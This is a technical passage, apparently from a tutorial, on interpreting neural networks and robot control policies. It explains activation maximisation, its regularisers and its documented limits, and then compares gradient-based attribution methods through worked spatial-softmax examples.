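Looking at the whole range takes more time, and the lower part is harder to interpret. Oikarinen and Weng cite human studies in which people could often interpret a channel's very strongest responses but soon struggled with the rest. Looking at the whole range also doesn't separate things that always occur together. Many of the patches that most excited the curve channel showed clocks, and the ranking alone can't show whether a channel detects clocks or curves. In recordings of a robot that picks up cups, the gripper is beside the cup in every frame where the cup is large and close, so a channel for either one will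 produce the same examples across the whole range. Telling them apart requires frames in which one appears without the other, and if the rollouts contain none, someone has to stage the scene or construct the image.

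## Synthesising images that excite a feature

Activation maximisation starts from random noise, keeps the network's weights fixed and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the response of a chosen channel. The resulting image does not depend on recordings in which a nearby cup and the gripper always appear together. If it showed the rim of a cup and no gripper, that would be evidence that the channel detects cups.

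Synthesising images that excite a feature has produced striking pictures from image classifiers, but it has a poor record on control networks. Even with classifiers, people predict a channel's responses at least as well from real images as from synthesised ones.

### The objective and the update step

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation as an optimisation problem:

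x* = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the image, f(x) is the feature's response to it, and ρ fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Without that limit, raising the contrast could increase the response forever. In the first layer, the total under the window is a weighted sum of pixels, so the best patch is simply the channel's own weights, scaled to size ρ. Later layers have no such formula, and the usual approach is gradient ascent:

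x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

Each step has size η and takes one forward pass to compute the response and one backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to every pixel. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to the average norm of their training images and stopped when the response was barely rising.

The choice of f determines what the image represents. In the notation used above for activation maps, the common choices are:

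| Target | Objective f(x) |
|---|---|
| Neuron (one channel in one cell) | F_c(i, j) |
| Channel | (1 / HW) · Σ F_c(i, j), summed over all cells |
| Direction | Σ v_c · F_c(i, j), summed over channels, in one cell or averaged over all |

Optimising an image to excite a single neuron changes only the pixels in that neuron's receptive field, while optimising for a channel tends to repeat one pattern across the whole image. The weights v of a direction can come from a factorisation of the layer, or from the 1 by 1 convolution that mixes channels before a spatial softmax. In most policies the backbone takes only the camera image as input, so the robot's joint readings don't affect the result unless the target is in the policy head. In that case, the experimenter has to choose values for them.

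A ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so if the target feature is zero after the ReLU on the starting noise image, its gradient is also zero and the image never changes. Erhan and colleagues maximised the value before the nonlinearity, which avoids this problem.

Their networks were small by current standards, with three layers trained on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They ran gradient ascent from nine random starting points per unit and were surprised that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. Most patterns also excited their own unit much more than the others. These results made it reasonable to treat one image as a summary of one unit, although this worked less well in larger networks.

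### Why the raw result is noise

On a modern classifier, the plain update produces an image full of fine, meaningless speckle that still excites the target strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that carefully tuning the step size does not help. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) also describes the results of unconstrained synthesis as often uninterpretable.

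Optimising an image can strongly excite a feature through changes that are individually too small to see, partly because the image has so many pixels. A 224-by-224 colour image holds 150,528 numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and the gradient of the feature's response with respect to each is only 0.001 in size. Changing every number by 0.01 in the favourable direction, less than three of the usual 256 brightness levels, then raises the response by about 1.5. The combined increase can be as large as the one a real object would produce. Adversarial examples, images that a tiny perturbation causes a network to misclassify, exploit the same effect.

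Some of the speckle also comes from the architecture. When a 3-pixel window moves two pixels at a time, pixels alternate between falling inside one window and two, so the gradient alternates too and produces a checkerboard pattern in the image. *Feature Visualization* names such strided convolutions and pooling as an important part of the cause, though Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert add that they do not fully understand the effect.

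### Constraining the image

Researchers have mostly worked on ways to keep the ascent near images that a camera could produce. A smoothness penalty subtracts the differences between neighbouring pixels from the objective:

f(x) − λ · Σ [(x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² + (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))²]

A larger λ gives a smoother image. Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect. Both suppress the speckle, but they also suppress real edges, which is a problem if the feature is an edge detector.

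Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, and often rotates and rescales it a little. Speckle depends on exact alignment with the network's windows, so a pattern that raises the activation in one position tends to lower it in the next, and cancels out over many steps. Larger shapes, such as the rim of a cup, survive because they look much the same after a shift of five pixels.

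Frequency-space parameterisation changes the variables. The program stores the image as a set of Fourier coefficients z, one for each fineness and direction of ripple, and updates those instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(s · z), z ← z + η · ∂f/∂z

The image is written as F⁻¹(s · z), where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, z holds the coefficients being optimised, and s scales each coefficient to match natural images, in which coarse patterns carry most of the energy. The gradient with respect to z contains a factor of s, and the resulting change in z is multiplied by s again in the image, so each frequency component grows in proportion to s². If s is inversely proportional to frequency, a ripple ten times finer grows a hundred times more slowly. Gradient ascent therefore tends to reach a different, smoother image, although the scaling changes neither the set of possible images nor which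 of them is best.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined frequency scaling, a similar correction for colour, and jitter. Their recipe is still a sensible default for photographs. It runs 2,560 steps of the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.05. Before each step, it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

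Another term pushes several images of the same feature to differ from one another. For one channel, the single best image suggested the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The varied set included images with no eyes, which suggested that the channel responds to fur texture instead. Dataset examples broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture. However, pushing the images to differ can also introduce details unrelated to the feature.

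Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply the frequency method to intermediate layers of three convolutional classifiers and a vision transformer, with 1,000 steps per image. In the convolutional network MobileNet, the images progress from edges through grids and honeycombs to fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. Their printed algorithm omits the scaling s. Under plain gradient ascent, using an unscaled Fourier transform is equivalent to optimising the pixels directly, apart from the overall step size, so anyone who copies the algorithm should add the scaling.

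Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, drop the goal of a maximal response. They want an image whose activations are distributed like those of real images that excite the feature. For each channel in a few layers, the program sorts the activations over all cells, averages the sorted lists of about 50 reference images, and penalises the mismatch rank by rank:

loss = (1/n) · Σ (a_k − r_k)²

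where a_k is the k-th largest of the n activations for the synthetic image and r_k is the average k-th largest for the references. Take a map of four cells and references with one cup each, so that the sorted responses are 4, 0, 0, 0. An image tiled with cups gives 4, 4, 4, 4. Its channel mean is four times that of the references, and ordinary activation maximisation would favour it, but its loss here is 12. For features inside the network, Görgün and colleagues also multiply each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the target, so that the grass behind a bird does not enter the image of a beak detector.

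VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than those from the frequency method or from MACO, a 2023 refinement of it that fixes the strength of each frequency and optimises only its phase. The VITAL paper tested images synthesised for a ResNet-50's classes using CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text. CLIP named the right class for 66.6% of the VITAL images, 12.9% of the MACO images and 6.7% of the frequency method's images, compared with 69.1% of real photographs.

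This improvement makes the synthesised images depend on the data. The supplement to *VITAL* reports that images lose coherence when the references are random pictures instead of pictures chosen for the class or feature. For a robot, the references would be the channel's dataset examples, and if they all contain both cup and gripper, matching their statistics will tend to reproduce both. The relevance weights may remove the gripper, but then separating it from the cup depends on the attribution method that supplied the weights.

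### Clouds of colour in CoinRun

On the CoinRun agent, synthesis produced first-layer images comparable to those from an image classifier, but it failed at layer 2b. There it produced only featureless clouds of colour, even though dataset examples had worked well for that layer.

They tried many remedies:

- more jitter and less jitter, though they considered rotation and rescaling less suitable because the game never rotates or rescales its frames;
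- a penalty on first-layer activations, to discourage pure black, white, red and other extreme colours, which shrank the garish area in the middle but did nothing else;
- other objectives, including factored directions in place of channels and "caricatures", which exaggerate the activations of a given frame;
- retraining the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated pictures of its objects;
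- adding noise to the training images, and a brief attempt at adversarial training.

None of them noticeably improved the quality of the images.

The researchers' explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual skill. An agent can recognise a coin from a small configuration of pixels because nothing else in the game has that configuration. This shortcut works on game frames but behaves unpredictably on other images, which are nearly all of what gradient ascent explores. Optimising over all images can therefore fail to produce a sensible result even for a feature whose meaning is clear on every frame the agent will ever see.

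This fits the contrast between the two methods in layer 2b, but the researchers did not test it directly, and the randomly generated pictures did not help, though they should have if a lack of visual variety were the whole problem. The researchers suspect that agents could still succeed by using shortcuts in the modified game, and therefore that what matters is the variety the task forces an agent to handle. They also note that the gradient has to pass through the early layers to reach the pixels, so memorised colour patterns there could spoil the images for every later layer.

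Results from other game agents are similar. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released several hundred trained Atari agents with software that includes activation maximisation. They found edge-like patterns in the first-layer weights of some agents, but never as crisp as those in vision models. They used real image patches and videos of the network's activity, rather than a synthesised image, to identify a neuron that detects submarines in the game Seaquest.

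### Few results from robots and cars

Successful uses on driving or manipulation networks are hard to find. The closest is *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), in which Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues trained policies for two simulated robot arms, a Fetch and a Jaco. They trained some policies with fixed visuals and others with domain randomisation, which varies the look of the simulated scene at random. To synthesise images, they ran 20 ascent steps of size 0.1 with blurring, jitter and rescaling. High-frequency patterns remained in the images, but Dai and colleagues still concluded that channels in the randomised policies respond to more complex patterns than those in the policies trained with fixed visuals. This comparison does not require images clear enough to identify what a given channel detects. The run was also very short compared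 with the 2,560 steps in *Feature Visualization*, so the result does not show how well the method could work on these arms.

Two papers on self-driving cars use real images rather than synthesised ones. For each of 4,096 neurons, *DeepDriving* (2015) averages the 100 frames, out of 21,100, that excited it most. The averages vary with the car's heading, the lane markings and the traffic. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) presents plain activation maps, which trace the outline of an unpaved road but contain mostly noise for a picture of a forest.

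Synthesis will probably work better on a policy whose ResNet-18 started from weights trained on photographs, since it works on classifiers trained that way. But a crisp image of fur from that backbone may only reflect its earlier training. Synthesising an image for the same channel with the original weights helps, because differences between the two images are more likely to relate to the robot's task. It also helps to run the code on a standard classifier first, as the CoinRun researchers did. If a classifier that normally gives clear images produces clouds of colour, the code probably has a fault.

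### Objectives for a spatial softmax

As with ranking frames, the right objective depends on the head. The channel's mean suits global average pooling, and a single cell suits a flattened map. A spatial softmax doesn't pass the mean to the controller, since raising the whole map uniformly leaves the coordinate unchanged.

The mismatch goes further than this one case. The gradient of the mean is the same for every cell, 1/HW, so the objective pushes the map in precisely the one direction that the softmax ignores. The image may still turn out useful, because few changes to the pixels raise every cell equally, but nothing in the objective favours a usable coordinate. Three maps from a row of five cells, at positions −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and with a temperature of 1, show how far the rankings can diverge:

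| Responses | Mean | Contrast at 0.5 | Weight at 0.5 | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 4, 0 | 0.8 | 4 | 93% | 0.46 |
| 5, 5, 5, 6, 5 | 5.2 | 1 | 40% | 0.13 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | 20% | 0 |

The mean is highest for the last map, which gives the controller the same coordinate as an empty table. The contrast column ranks the maps by how clearly they mark a position. It is the response in one cell minus the average of the others:

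contrast = F(i, j) − average of F(m, n) over all other cells

An objective even closer to the head is the logarithm of the softmax weight on the chosen cell:

log p(i, j) = F(i, j)/T − log Σ exp(F(m, n)/T)

The gradient of log p(i, j) with respect to the activations is (1 − p(i, j))/T for the chosen cell and −p(m, n)/T for every other cell. Gradient ascent therefore raises the activation of the chosen cell and lowers the others, with the strongest push on the most active ones, which would shift the coordinate furthest from the target. The gradients sum to zero, so raising the whole map uniformly does not increase the objective.

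The ascent can satisfy both objectives by suppressing the rest of the map. *Feature Visualization* reports the same problem in classifiers, where maximising the probability of a class often makes the alternatives unlikely instead of making the class likely, and gives worse images than maximising the score before the softmax. On a robot, suppression elsewhere does move the coordinate, so the effect is real, but the image may then contain things that suppress the feature as well as things that excite it. Synthesising a second image for the raw response F(i, j) helps to separate the two.

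The target should be the mixed map that enters the softmax. Repeating the synthesis for a few well-separated cells away from the border helps catch a pattern that works in only one place. These objectives come from the layer's arithmetic rather than robot experiments, so the final map and coordinate are worth checking for each image.

### What people learn from the images

An image that looks meaningful may not help anyone predict how the network will respond. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well images help people make such predictions in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. In one condition the reference images were synthetic, made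 by the method of *Feature Visualization*, and in another they were photographs.

The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs, against 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. With a single strongly activating image instead of the full set, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on channels chosen for their readable images than on random ones.

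Testing on photographs may seem unfair, since photographic references resemble the test images. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how a network treats natural inputs, which is also what a robot's owner wants to know. A more serious limit is that the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's responses. This made the task about as easy as it could be, so the 82% is close to an upper bound.

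The case for synthesis rests on its claim to isolate causes, and the first task did not test that. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore showed people two copies of one photograph, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a different place, and asked which copy still excited the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eye and not to its whole face should be able to tell. The experiment had 323 crowd workers, split among five kinds of reference image:

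| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred outside the key region | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did, and mixing the two added nothing. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, without using any references, scored 63%. The fixed square may have been too blunt to cover only the part that mattered, which would have hidden some real understanding. Even so, the experiment directly tested the claimed advantage of synthetic images, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of it.

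Both experiments used the 2017 method. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge images made by newer methods, and VITAL did much better than MACO. For features inside the network, participants rated how closely the synthetic image resembled real patches that excite the feature. VITAL builds its images from the statistics of such patches, so a high rating is partly a result of how it works. The ratings also don't measure whether people can use the images to predict a feature's response.

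A robot's recordings might narrow the gap between dataset examples and synthetic images, because they are less varied than a photograph collection and so provide less reliable dataset examples. But the same lack of variety also seems to ruin the synthetic images in CoinRun.

### Synthesised images take a different path

A synthesised image can excite a unit without showing what that unit responds to in photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed this by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. One unit then responded to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation on the same unit produced a doughnut. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, manipulated trained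 classifiers so that both their synthetic images and their dataset examples changed, with a loss of accuracy below 1%.

Few robot owners need to fear a saboteur, so the more relevant finding concerns an untouched network. Geirhos and colleagues synthesised images for the classes of InceptionV1 and compared the activations that these images caused in every layer with those from photographs of the same class. They put the correlations r on a common scale:

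similarity = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_same comes from two photographs of the same class, r_different from photographs of different classes, and r_synthetic from a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class. A value of 1 means the network processes a synthetic cat much as it processes a real cat, and 0 means the synthetic cat is no closer to a real cat than a pizza is. The value stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

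Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in colour and texture. But the difference extended into middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. The test covered only the final classes, which are many layers from the pixels, so the results might be better for a channel in an early or middle layer.

The same check can be run on a robot, using frames with a cup as the one class and frames without a cup as the others. Frames from a fixed camera all show the same table and background, so r_different may be nearly as high as r_same, which would make the scale unstable. Comparing only the cells around the cup should help.

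Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that better regularisers cannot remove. Even if synthesis finds the images with the highest and lowest responses, and both values are known, this is not enough to guarantee, for an arbitrary neural network, a correct prediction of whether a new image's response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. Predicting the midpoint minimises the worst-case error, which is still half the range.

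The limit holds even for very simple functions. Let a be the amount of cup in an image and b the amount of gripper, both between 0 and 1, and compare two channels:

f₁ = 0.9a + 0.1b

f₂ = 0.1a + 0.9b

Suppose two channels both have a minimum response of 0, when the image contains neither a cup nor a gripper, and a maximum of 1, when it contains both in full. Activation maximisation returns the same image for each channel, a cup with a gripper, even though the first responds to a cup alone with 0.9 and the second with 0.1. Synthesis includes the gripper in full if it raises the response even slightly, and would leave it out only if it contributed nothing or lowered the response.

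The theorem is about worst-case guarantees, and a typical channel may be better behaved. It also assumes that only the extremes are available, but dataset examples from across the range supply some of the missing information. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. If the image for a robot's channel is a red ring, the next step is to put a red bowl, a white cup and a flat red disc under the camera, one at a time and with the gripper out of view, and record the channel's response to each.

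## Attributing an action to hidden features

A channel can respond only to cups and still have no influence on the arm. Attribution therefore starts from one number in the action that the policy outputs, such as the shoulder torque, and divides it among the activations of a hidden layer.

The plain gradient is the simplest tool, but it only measures how sensitive the action is to each feature. Gradient times activation, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation instead divide the action among the features. They agree if everything after the chosen layer is linear and has no constant terms. A spatial softmax is not linear, so if one follows that layer, a channel can get nearly all the credit under one method and almost none under another.

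### The gradient of a spatial softmax

Suppose a cup channel's activation map is a single row of three cells, at positions −1, 0 and 1. Its activations are 0, 0 and 2, so the cup is on the right. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 1, 1 and 7.39, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.107, 0.107 and 0.787. The coordinate is −0.107 + 0.787 = 0.68. In this example, the head simply outputs this coordinate as the arm's sideways speed, with positive speeds to the right.

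Raising one activation raises that cell's weight and lowers the others, because the weights have to add up to 1. Writing a_i for the activation of cell i, p_i for its weight and T for the temperature:

∂p_i/∂a_i = p_i · (1 − p_i) / T

∂p_j/∂a_i = −p_i · p_j / T, for any other cell j

The coordinate x is the sum of p_j · x_j over all cells. Multiplying each of these derivatives by its cell's position and adding them up gives

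∂x/∂a_i = p_i · (x_i − x) / T

The gradient is therefore the cell's weight times its distance from the current coordinate, divided by the temperature. *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation* (2023) derives the same product for networks that locate a person's joints and gives it as the reason they train slowly, since a cell with little weight has hardly any gradient.

For the three cells, the gradients are −0.179, −0.072 and 0.251. They add up to zero, as they must if raising all cells equally leaves the coordinate unchanged. The negative values reflect competition between cells, which Levine and colleagues call lateral inhibition. A new response on the left would pull the coordinate left. The left cell is inactive in this frame, so its share in the speed is zero despite its nonzero gradient.

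### Gradient times activation

Multiplying each gradient by the activation removes the credit from inactive cells. If G(a) is the chosen output as a function of the layer's activations, the credit of activation i is

a_i · ∂G/∂a_i

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this formula, which takes a single backward pass, for all its hidden-layer attributions. In the example, the left and middle cells get 0 and the right cell gets 2 · 0.251 = 0.50. But the speed is 0.68, and it would be 0 if the right cell were inactive too, so the attributions leave 0.18 unaccounted for.

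The gap arises because the gradient changes as the activation grows. With an activation of a on the right and zeros elsewhere, the gradient is 3e^a / (e^a + 2)². It starts at 0.333, peaks at 0.375 when a is about 0.7, and falls to 0.251 at a = 2. Gradient times activation multiplies this final value by the full activation of 2, as if the gradient had been constant.

The error gets worse for stronger responses:

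| Response on the right | Coordinate | Gradient | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.364 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.251 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 0.947 | 0.051 | 0.205 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

At a response of 8, the cup almost completely determines the coordinate but gets less than 1% of the credit. A low softmax temperature has the same effect. *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression* multiplies activations by 10 before the softmax by default, equivalent to a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, even our response of 2 would get a credit of about one ten-millionth. Ranking such a policy's channels by gradient times activation could put its most confident detectors last.

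This problem, known as saturation, also occurs without a softmax. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 its gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output it alone produced. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes the opposite error, in which a response gets too much credit. If a unit in the head passes on only the part of a response above 1, a response of 1.1 adds only 0.1 to the output but is credited with 1.1.

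### Integrated gradients

The remedy is to average the gradient over the whole climb. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves all activations together in a straight line from a baseline b to their actual values a:

credit of i = (a_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂a_i (b + α(a − b)) dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activations, and the gradient inside the integral is evaluated at each point along this path. With a baseline of zero, the left and middle cells get no credit because their activations stay at zero. The right cell's gradient averages 0.340 as its activation goes from 0 to 2, so its credit is 2 · 0.340 = 0.68, which is the full speed.

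The credits always account for the whole change in the output:

Σ credits = G(a) − G(b)

This property is called completeness. A short step along the line changes the output by each activation's gradient times the distance it moved, summed over all activations. The integral adds up these small changes separately for each activation, so the resulting credits sum to the total change in output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". A credit of 0.68 is therefore an amount of speed, in the same units as the output, and not just a score for ranking.

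The CoinRun researchers applied the method to layer 2b of their game agent, using the value estimate as the output and zero activations as the baseline. The credits for a frame add up to the agent's value estimate minus the estimate that the later layers produce from zero activations. That baseline estimate was of the same order of magnitude as the average estimate.

A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly for a real network, so the researchers replaced it with an average over ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1:

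credit of i ≈ a_i · (1/10) · Σ ∂G/∂a_i (α · a)

This takes little compute because the backbone runs only once up to the chosen layer, and each of the ten steps runs only the layers after it. In the three-cell example, the ten steps give 0.671 instead of 0.680. The error comes from sampling each step at its far end. Sampling in the middle of each step (0.05, 0.15 and so on) reduces it to less than 0.001.

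However, ten steps are not always enough. If the response is 8, the coordinate has already reached 0.947 halfway along the path, so most of the steps fall where it barely changes. Ten steps then give 0.86 instead of 0.999, and 100 steps give 0.986. Completeness makes such errors easy to catch, because the credits should sum to the actual change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, and they recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it doesn't match.

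### Why the path matters

Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it. Suppose the middle cell also responds, with an activation of 1, perhaps because the cup's handle extends into it. The activations are now 0, 1 and 2, and the coordinate falls from 0.680 to 0.575. The credits depend on the order in which the activations rise from zero:

| Path from zero | Middle cell | Right cell | Sum |
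|---|---|---|---|
| Right cell first, then middle | −0.105 | 0.680 | 0.575 |
| Middle cell first, then right | 0 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Both together, in a straight line | −0.089 | 0.664 | 0.575 |

The middle cell receives no attribution if it rises first, because a response at position 0 cannot move a coordinate that is already 0. If it rises last, the entire drop is attributed to it.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line by listing requirements that any attribution method should meet. They claimed that only path-based methods meet most of them, and that among single paths only the straight line treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a flaw in the first claim. It relies on a theorem from economics about sharing a project's cost, which assumes that extra demand never lowers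 the cost. A network's output can fall when an activation rises, as it does in the table, so the theorem does not carry over without a further requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that even the repaired results fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The straight line is best understood as a reasonable convention, so the evidence for a conclusion about a robot is weak if it depends on whether a cell's credit is −0.105 or 0.

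The line can also start in the image. Dhamdhere and colleagues fade in the camera image from black and follow each hidden activation as it changes, usually along a curve. A unit's conductance is the integral of the output's gradient along that curve:

conductance of i = ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂a_i · (da_i/dα) dα

The conductances of a layer add up to the output for the real image minus the output for the black one. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows how to compute them in about the same time as ordinary integrated gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls conductance "arguably the most principled application" of integrated gradients inside a network, although recent benchmarks have used variants, including one that follows a straight line between the layer's activations for the two images. Both paths go outside what the robot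 normally encounters. Conductance fades the image, so the backbone has to process dark scenes. The straight-line variant scales the activations instead, which may give the head combinations that no image would produce.

Experiments on an image classifier do not clearly favour either gradient times activation or the path methods. Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring channels in each of 100 photographs, disabled them one at a time, and compared each channel's score with the resulting drop in the classifier's output. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They warn that this test favours gradient times activation because disabling a single channel resembles taking a gradient. In their other test, they used each measure to choose five channels and trained a small classifier on those alone. Over four sets of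 classes, its accuracy averaged 69% with conductance, 57% with gradient times activation and 47% with activation.

Their classifier test measured the output before its final softmax, so it provides little evidence about heads in which a softmax immediately follows the channels being studied. The table of growing responses above is a good reason to prefer integrated gradients for those heads.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

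Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and passes it backwards, one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require each layer's shares, called relevances, to add up to the same total. Their basic rule divides the relevance R_k of a unit k among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed:

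share passed from k to i = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ a_h w_hk

where w_ik is the weight from i to k and the sum runs over all inputs h of that unit. An input that worked against the unit's total gets a share of the opposite sign.

In the three-cell example, the step from weights to coordinate is linear, so the rule applies directly. The contributions p_i · x_i are −0.107, 0 and 0.787, and they add up to 0.68. The next step back, through the softmax, needs a different rule. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give the one now used for language models, which approximates the softmax by a straight line at the current activations:

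relevance of a_i = a_i · (relevance of p_i − p_i · total relevance)

For the right cell this comes to 2 · (0.787 − 0.787 · 0.68) = 0.50, the same as gradient times activation and short by the same 0.18. The results match because this rule can be derived from gradient times input, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows. Ancona and colleagues proved that the basic version of LRP is also equivalent to gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. LRP therefore has the same saturation problem in the kind of head that many robots use.

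Skipping a spatial softmax in LRP would leave the channels with no relevance, because the softmax weights multiply fixed positions. In a language model such as BERT, the weights multiply other activations, which can receive the relevance instead. You et al. found that skipping the softmax improved LRP in BERT's middle and late layers, bringing its attributions closer to the effect of removing words.

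LRP can also assign different relevance to the same inputs in two networks that compute the same function. In an example from You and colleagues, a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4, and LRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors at each multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Gradients and integrated gradients do not depend on the order of multiplication.

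### A strong response with no credit

Now give the policy a second channel, which detects wood grain. Its activations are 6, 5 and 4, but the head multiplies its coordinate by zero:

| Channel | Activations | Gradients | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0, 0, 2 | −0.179, −0.072, 0.251 | 0, 0, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0.68 |
| grain | 6, 5, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

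The grain channel's activations add up to 15, against 2 for the cup channel, but changing the grain activations cannot affect the speed, so every gradient-based method gives them zero attribution.

Real networks show a milder form of the same pattern. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) computed integrated gradients, also with ten steps, for the hidden layers of a ResNet-50 classifier on 50,000 photographs. In every layer, credit was concentrated in fewer channels than activation was. They also point out that a highly active channel can push the output down, which an activation map can't show because activations after a ReLU are never negative.

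### Adding up by channel and by position

Layer 2b of the CoinRun agent has 32 channels and 32 by 32 positions, so each frame yields 32,768 credits. Summing them over positions gives one number per channel, and summing them over channels gives one number per position, which can be drawn as a heat map. With integrated gradients, either set of sums still adds up to the whole change in output. In the example above, the channel sums are 0.68 for the cup and 0 for the grain, and the position sums are 0, 0 and 0.68.

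Summing by channel discards location, and opposite effects can cancel. With one cup on the left and another on the right, the cup channel's activations are 2, 0 and 2, the coordinate is 0, and the arm stays still. Integrated gradients gives the cells −0.83, 0 and 0.83, which add up to 0. The channel summary therefore doesn't distinguish the cup channel from the grain channel, although the arm is still only because two strong effects cancel. Melander and colleagues avoid this by summing each channel's positive and negative attributions separately, which would give 0.83 and −0.83 here.

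Summing credits by position discards which channel each came from, and credits can again cancel. Suppose a person's hand is reaching for a single cup on the right. A hand channel responds with 2 in the cup's cell, and the head subtracts the hand's coordinate from the cup's. That cell then gets 0.68 from the cup channel and −0.68 from the hand channel. These sum to 0, so the heat map is blank where the cup and hand are, which is the only part of the image that matters here.

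In one case, the channel sum is more reliable than the credits of its cells. Adding 5 to every cell of the original map gives activations of 5, 5 and 7 and leaves the speed at 0.68. Measured from zero, the cells' credits change from 0, 0 and 0.68 to −1.39, −0.31 and 2.38, but their sum is still 0.68. These large credits mostly reflect the uniform rise, which doesn't affect the head's output.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls both kinds of sum "extremely lossy" and proposes grouping activations by matrix factorisation instead. The CoinRun researchers factorised the credits rather than the activations. Because the factorisation requires non-negative numbers, they first separated positive from negative credits and stacked the two sets as if they came from different frames. In one frame, with the channels reduced to four features, the ten largest of about 4,000 credits made up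 more than 80% of the total, ignoring signs. When credit is this concentrated, listing the ten largest entries with their features and positions shows most of it and avoids both kinds of cancellation.

### Reading the signs

A positive credit means the activation raised the output compared with the baseline, and a negative one means it lowered it. Whether a higher output is good depends on what the output measures. For CoinRun's value estimate, the researchers describe positive credit as good news and negative credit as bad news. Credit for a torque or a sideways speed has no such meaning. Positive credit for our arm's sideways speed means "further right", and reversing the axis would reverse the sign of every credit.

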